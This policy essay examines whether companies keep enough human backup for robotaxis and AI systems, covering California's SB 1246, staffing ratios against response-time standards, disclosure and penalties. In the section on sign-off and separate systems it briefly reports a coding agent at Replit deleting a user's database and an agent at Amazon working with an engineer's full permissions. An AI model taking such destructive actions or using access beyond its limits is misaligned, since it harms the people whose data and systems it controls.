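Staffing plans would be better evidence of cause than crash counts. An operator that forecasts its costs must assume some number of vehicles per agent for each future quarter. Internal drafts could show whether planners based that number on records of how often the cars needed help or on a cost that managers had already promised investors. Messages from the weeks before an earnings call would show whether anyone objected to a launch, and who overruled them.

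Cohn and Wardlaw describe an ideal experiment in which a researcher gives extra money to one of two identical companies at random and compares their injuries. The equivalent here would be two identical robotaxi companies, only one of which has promised investors a date. Nobody can arrange that, but some real events come close. For example, China's suspension of new permits after the Wuhan stoppage affected Baidu's rivals as well as Baidu. If the rivals that urgently needed funding then gave each assistant more cars than those with plenty of cash, and their software was no better, financial pressure would be a likely cause.

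Researchers could also compare support staffing at Klarna or code review at Anthropic before and after each company went public, alongside similar companies that stayed private. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because companies tend to list when they are growing quickly, and growth itself strains human backup.

It is easier to test whether a given number of agents is too few. When several agents call in sick on the same night, fewer people support the same software. An operator's logs would show how much longer cars waited on those nights, how often agents gave wrong advice, and how many vehicles blocked a road.

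## Which rules and incentives keep human backup adequate?

California nearly limited the number of robotaxis that one remote worker may support, but in 2026 its legislature removed the limit from a bill and passed rules on emergency response instead. Other measures act earlier, by addressing what companies tell investors or what they gain from inadequate human backup.

### Disclosure

If a company has to publish how many remote agents are on duty, how often they step in and how fast they respond, it can't easily tell investors that it has almost eliminated human backup.

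There is some evidence from mining that this works. A 2010 US law required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines under other owners. The rule reduced injuries by about 13% and safety citations by 11%, and output per worker fell by about 1%.

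In January 2026, Senator Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would make NHTSA collect figures on miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries for automated vehicles (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). On 31 March, after the seven companies had refused to say how often their remote staff step in, he announced that a second bill would follow. It would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, signal delay and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The announcement did not mention a minimum number of staff.

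Several of the companies called their intervention rates a trade secret. That objection is weaker against a rule that covers every company, since each would also see its rivals' rates. A regulator could also collect the figures in confidence and publish them a year later.

Defining an intervention is harder. Markey's letter to Waymo (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites an anonymous former remote operator who reported intervening about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles for 2020. Both figures could be right if most of the operator's interventions didn't meet California's definition of a disengagement.

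California has since dropped disengagement reports. The *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains that the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report system failures and "immobilizations" instead. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an immobilization as a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely.

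This definition leaves out most of the harm that a shortage of remote assistants causes. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, but the city counted only 63 manual retrievals. On those numbers, about 4% of the stops would count as immobilizations. A car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes while waiting for advice and then drove on would not appear in the figures.

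### Pay, insurance and penalties

Musk's pay award has a milestone for a million robotaxis that does not depend on how well Tesla supports them. A board could add a condition, for example that no shares vest for fleet growth in a year when cars blocked emergency crews for longer than a set time. The main objection is that managers can meet a badly chosen safety target without preventing serious accidents. The drilling company Transocean paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year 11 people died on its Deepwater Horizon rig, because its overall incident rate had been low. A remote support target that covered only the average day would have the same flaw.

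Insurance can make understaffing the human backup expensive before anything goes wrong, if the insurer can see staffing levels and expects low staffing to lead to claims. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between profit pressure and injuries where employers paid more for injuries, which gives this idea some support. But premiums reflect the risk of crashes better than the risk of blocked roads, and insurers have few past citywide breakdowns to base prices on.

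Penalties can cover that gap if they are large enough. California's Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect in July 2028. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the law allows fines of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, and up to $5,000 for other violations.

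If all 63 cars retrieved by hand in the blackout had drawn the maximum fine, Waymo would have owed $630,000. Doubling its 70 remote agents would cost nearly $10 million a year in wages at $25 an hour, so a company that expected one such blackout a year would spend less on fines than on the extra agents.

The DMV's new powers are a stronger threat. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did. Under rules adopted in April 2026, it can also reduce a company's fleet size, service area or hours, or require a person in the car. Waymo was providing more than a million trips a month in California in late 2025. If DMV restrictions halved that number for a month, and each trip brought in $15, Waymo would lose about $7.5 million in revenue. Investors who track the number of cars and cities would also notice the restrictions.

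Ordinary traffic violations carry much less risk for the company. California police can now give a robotaxi company a notice of noncompliance, but the rules attach no penalty to the notice. The officer leaves it in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV. The Assembly Committee on Transportation points out that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and that it is unclear how they could check whether the company sent the notice.

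British law makes it easier for victims to recover money. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim first and can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. An insurer has more money and expertise to pursue that claim than an injured pedestrian does. This arrangement is also better than what happened after Uber's crash in Arizona, where prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

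### What California requires of remote staff

California requires remote drivers to hold a DMV permit, but remote assistants need only a valid driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The DMV had first proposed permits for both. It also accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep its assistants in the Philippines.

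California leaves the number of assistants to the company. An early draft would have made manufacturers assess and report a maximum number of vehicles, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The January 2026 text instead had them describe how they decide how many assistants must be available at a given time (California DMV, 2026). The description is useful to an investigator after a breakdown, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing a low number.

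The rules on contact with emergency crews are more specific. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, requires a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and a two-way voice link in each car. Staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Officials can also order robotaxis out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

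During the blackout, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. A few more telephone staff could have answered those calls, but the person who answers may not be able to move the car if the remote assistants have a backlog. A company could therefore meet the 30-second rule and still leave a fire engine waiting.

Senate Bill 1246 tries to deal with the car as well as the call. The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) says that companies must:

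- dispatch a local technician immediately after a crash or when emergency officials ask for one
- tell local authorities where their cars are when a failure across the fleet may create a hazard
- report response times to the DMV every quarter, for publication in summary form
- have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions at once.

The last duty may not require more staff, although it sounds like a staffing rule. A company with 70 agents can hold about 70 sessions at once, so a good network might be enough to comply.

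For cars without a steering wheel, SB 1246 requires that remote staff be able to put the car in neutral, move it as an official directs, or turn it off and keep it still. If "or" lets the company choose among these options, it could comply by turning off a car that is blocking the road. The first version of the bill required an emergency steering wheel, but a physical control helps only if someone can reach it. In August 2025, a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to reach and move an automated vehicle stranded near a grass fire, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* (Office of Senator Dave Cortese).

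Congress could override much of this. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026), the SELF DRIVE Act, a federal bill introduced in February 2026, would explicitly replace state and local laws on automated vehicles. Federal politicians have so far shown more interest in where remote workers are located. The Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) requested an investigation of foreign remote staff in a letter that questioned their knowledge of English and American road signs. Those are fair questions about training, but moving 35 agents from Manila to Michigan would not shorten the queue during a blackout.

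### A fixed ratio or a response time

The first version of Senate Bill 1246 required one remote worker for every three robotaxis. Legislators relaxed the ratio to one for every five, and an Assembly committee then recommended removing it. The service workers' union SEIU sponsored the bill and wanted the new jobs to be in the United States. Tesla and Zoox were among the companies that opposed the bill. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* listed the ratio among the bill's "arbitrary and prescriptive mandates".

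Some research supported the ratio of one to five. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) cites a study by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person could best supervise five to seven automated vehicles, and up to nine for a short time. Supervisors with only three tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and intervene needlessly. But Bogg and Birrell studied people who watch vehicles continuously. Waymo's agents answer requests and don't watch particular cars, so the study is weak evidence of how many agents Waymo needs. It also doesn't support the committee's remark that higher ratios are still safe when the ratio is as high as one to 43.

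One agent for every five cars would be expensive. Waymo's fleet of 3,000 would need 600 agents on duty instead of 70. At the wage and hours used earlier, the annual bill would rise from about $10 million to $82 million, or by about $2.80 a ride. If each car made one 30-second request an hour, the agents would be idle 96% of the time. But in the earlier example of a power cut, with 1,000 requests of two minutes each, the last car would wait about two minutes for an agent instead of 28.

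A performance standard sets the required result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Suppose agents must answer 99% of requests within 30 seconds. By Erlang's formula, 29 agents could do this for the same 3,000 cars on an ordinary day, which is about 100 cars each. If the rule also applied during the power cut, the company would need about 990 agents, because none would finish a first case in time to start a second. About 200 would be enough during the power cut if the limit were ten minutes.

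The company would not need all 200 at their desks. It could keep trained people on call, or improve the software so that fewer cars need help at a dark junction. That freedom is the best argument for a performance standard over a ratio. Under a ratio, a company that halves its cars' need for help must still employ the same number of people.

China's experience shows how quickly a ratio can become outdated. In December 2023, trial guidelines from its transport ministry called for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. Pony.ai has since reported 20 vehicles per assistant, and WeRide 40. Either local authorities have allowed looser ratios, or the companies count different staff from those the ministry meant. Outsiders could judge whether WeRide's ratio was a mistake only if its safety record were public.

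A performance standard can also be too loose if it is measured over a whole year. At one request per vehicle-hour, the fleet would make about 16.4 million requests a year, and a 99% target would allow 164,000 late answers. The company could miss the deadline for all 1,000 requests in the power cut and still answer 99.99% of the year's requests on time. The standard therefore has to apply separately to each city and each hour.

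| Rule | How a company could meet it with a thin backup | How a regulator could prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Count trainees, supervisors or people busy with other work | Count only certified agents who are free to take requests, against cars on the road |
| Fast answer | Have someone answer at once who cannot solve the problem | Measure the time until the car is out of the way |
| Fast answer to requests | Program cars to request help less often | Also publish how long cars block traffic, whether or not they asked for help |
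| Yearly average | Do well on quiet days and fail in an emergency | Set a separate limit for emergencies and test it with unannounced drills |

Companies also object to deadlines on practical grounds. The first version of Senate Bill 1246 gave technicians ten minutes to reach an incident. Companies replied that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes and that some highway exits are more than 60 miles apart. A later draft, described in the California Legislature's *SB 1246*, allowed 20 minutes and required technicians to meet that limit only 90% of the time. The final law replaced this requirement with guidelines that the DMV must write by July 2028.

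Emergencies are hard to define too. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) warned that the June draft would treat any event affecting "multiple" vehicles as fleetwide, so dispatchers might receive many minor alerts. A threshold such as 5% of the cars in a city would avoid that, but it might give a company a reason to report a figure just below the threshold.

On balance, a response-time limit that also applies in emergencies is the better rule for robotaxis, because emergencies are when having too few remote staff does the most harm. A staff-to-vehicle ratio is easier to check, so it may suit a new service until the regulator has a year or two of data on requests for help.

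### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard for the whole system rather than for the human backup, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If nobody in the car is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act also makes it a crime for the companies involved to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, which is directly relevant when they hide human backup. The details of operator licensing depend on further regulations, and the government planned to have the full regulatory system working in the second half of 2027.

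Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to a general rule on human backup. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties cover authority and information well, but the Act doesn't specify how many people are needed or how quickly they must respond. An organisation might comply on paper with one trained supervisor who can stop the system, even if 500 cases are waiting.

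The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so there is no evidence yet of their effect. They also won't cover most of the systems discussed here. Cars fall largely under separate vehicle law, and ordinary support chatbots and coding agents do not usually count as high-risk.

### The right to reach a person

A Spanish customer service law of December 2025 gives customers of large companies and essential services the right to speak to a person, and bars companies from relying on automated systems alone. It also sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Companies had a year to adapt, so the law has had little time to affect staffing.

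The right to a person makes it harder for a company to keep customers with a bot until they give up, because the company can no longer hide how to reach someone. Companies object that customers with simple questions will skip a bot that could have helped them, which raises costs for everyone. The bigger weakness is that the person may lack the authority to solve the problem, as Jake Moffatt found with Air Canada's staff. A company can meet a three-minute target with agents who only read out the policy. A regulator could catch this by asking a sample of customers a week later whether anyone had solved their problem.

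The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2025, would require companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI and to transfer the customer on request to a human agent in the United States. Like the California bill, it combines a safeguard for the public with protection for domestic jobs. Customers need an agent who can solve their problem, such as by blocking a stolen card, but that agent could work in any country.

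### Sign-off and separate systems

For commercial software, many of the rules on human review come from contracts. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires companies that handle card payments to keep test systems separate from live ones and to enforce the separation with access controls. When people review custom code by hand, the reviewer must be someone other than the code's author, and management must approve the result.

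Separation is the stronger of the two because it works even when nobody is paying attention. Replit promised it after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. A company can still undermine it by giving an agent an engineer's full permissions, as happened at Amazon. Separation also slows engineers down when they need live data to find a fault.

Mandatory sign-off is easier to evade. A reviewer can approve 100 changes in an hour without reading them, and the log will still show 100 approvals. Here too, a regulator or customer could set a standard for results instead of counting signatures. The company would plant known faults in a small share of changes and report the percentage its reviewers caught before release. The equivalent figure was 39% for the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues tested. A company that had to publish a result like that would find it harder to tell investors that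 people still check the code.
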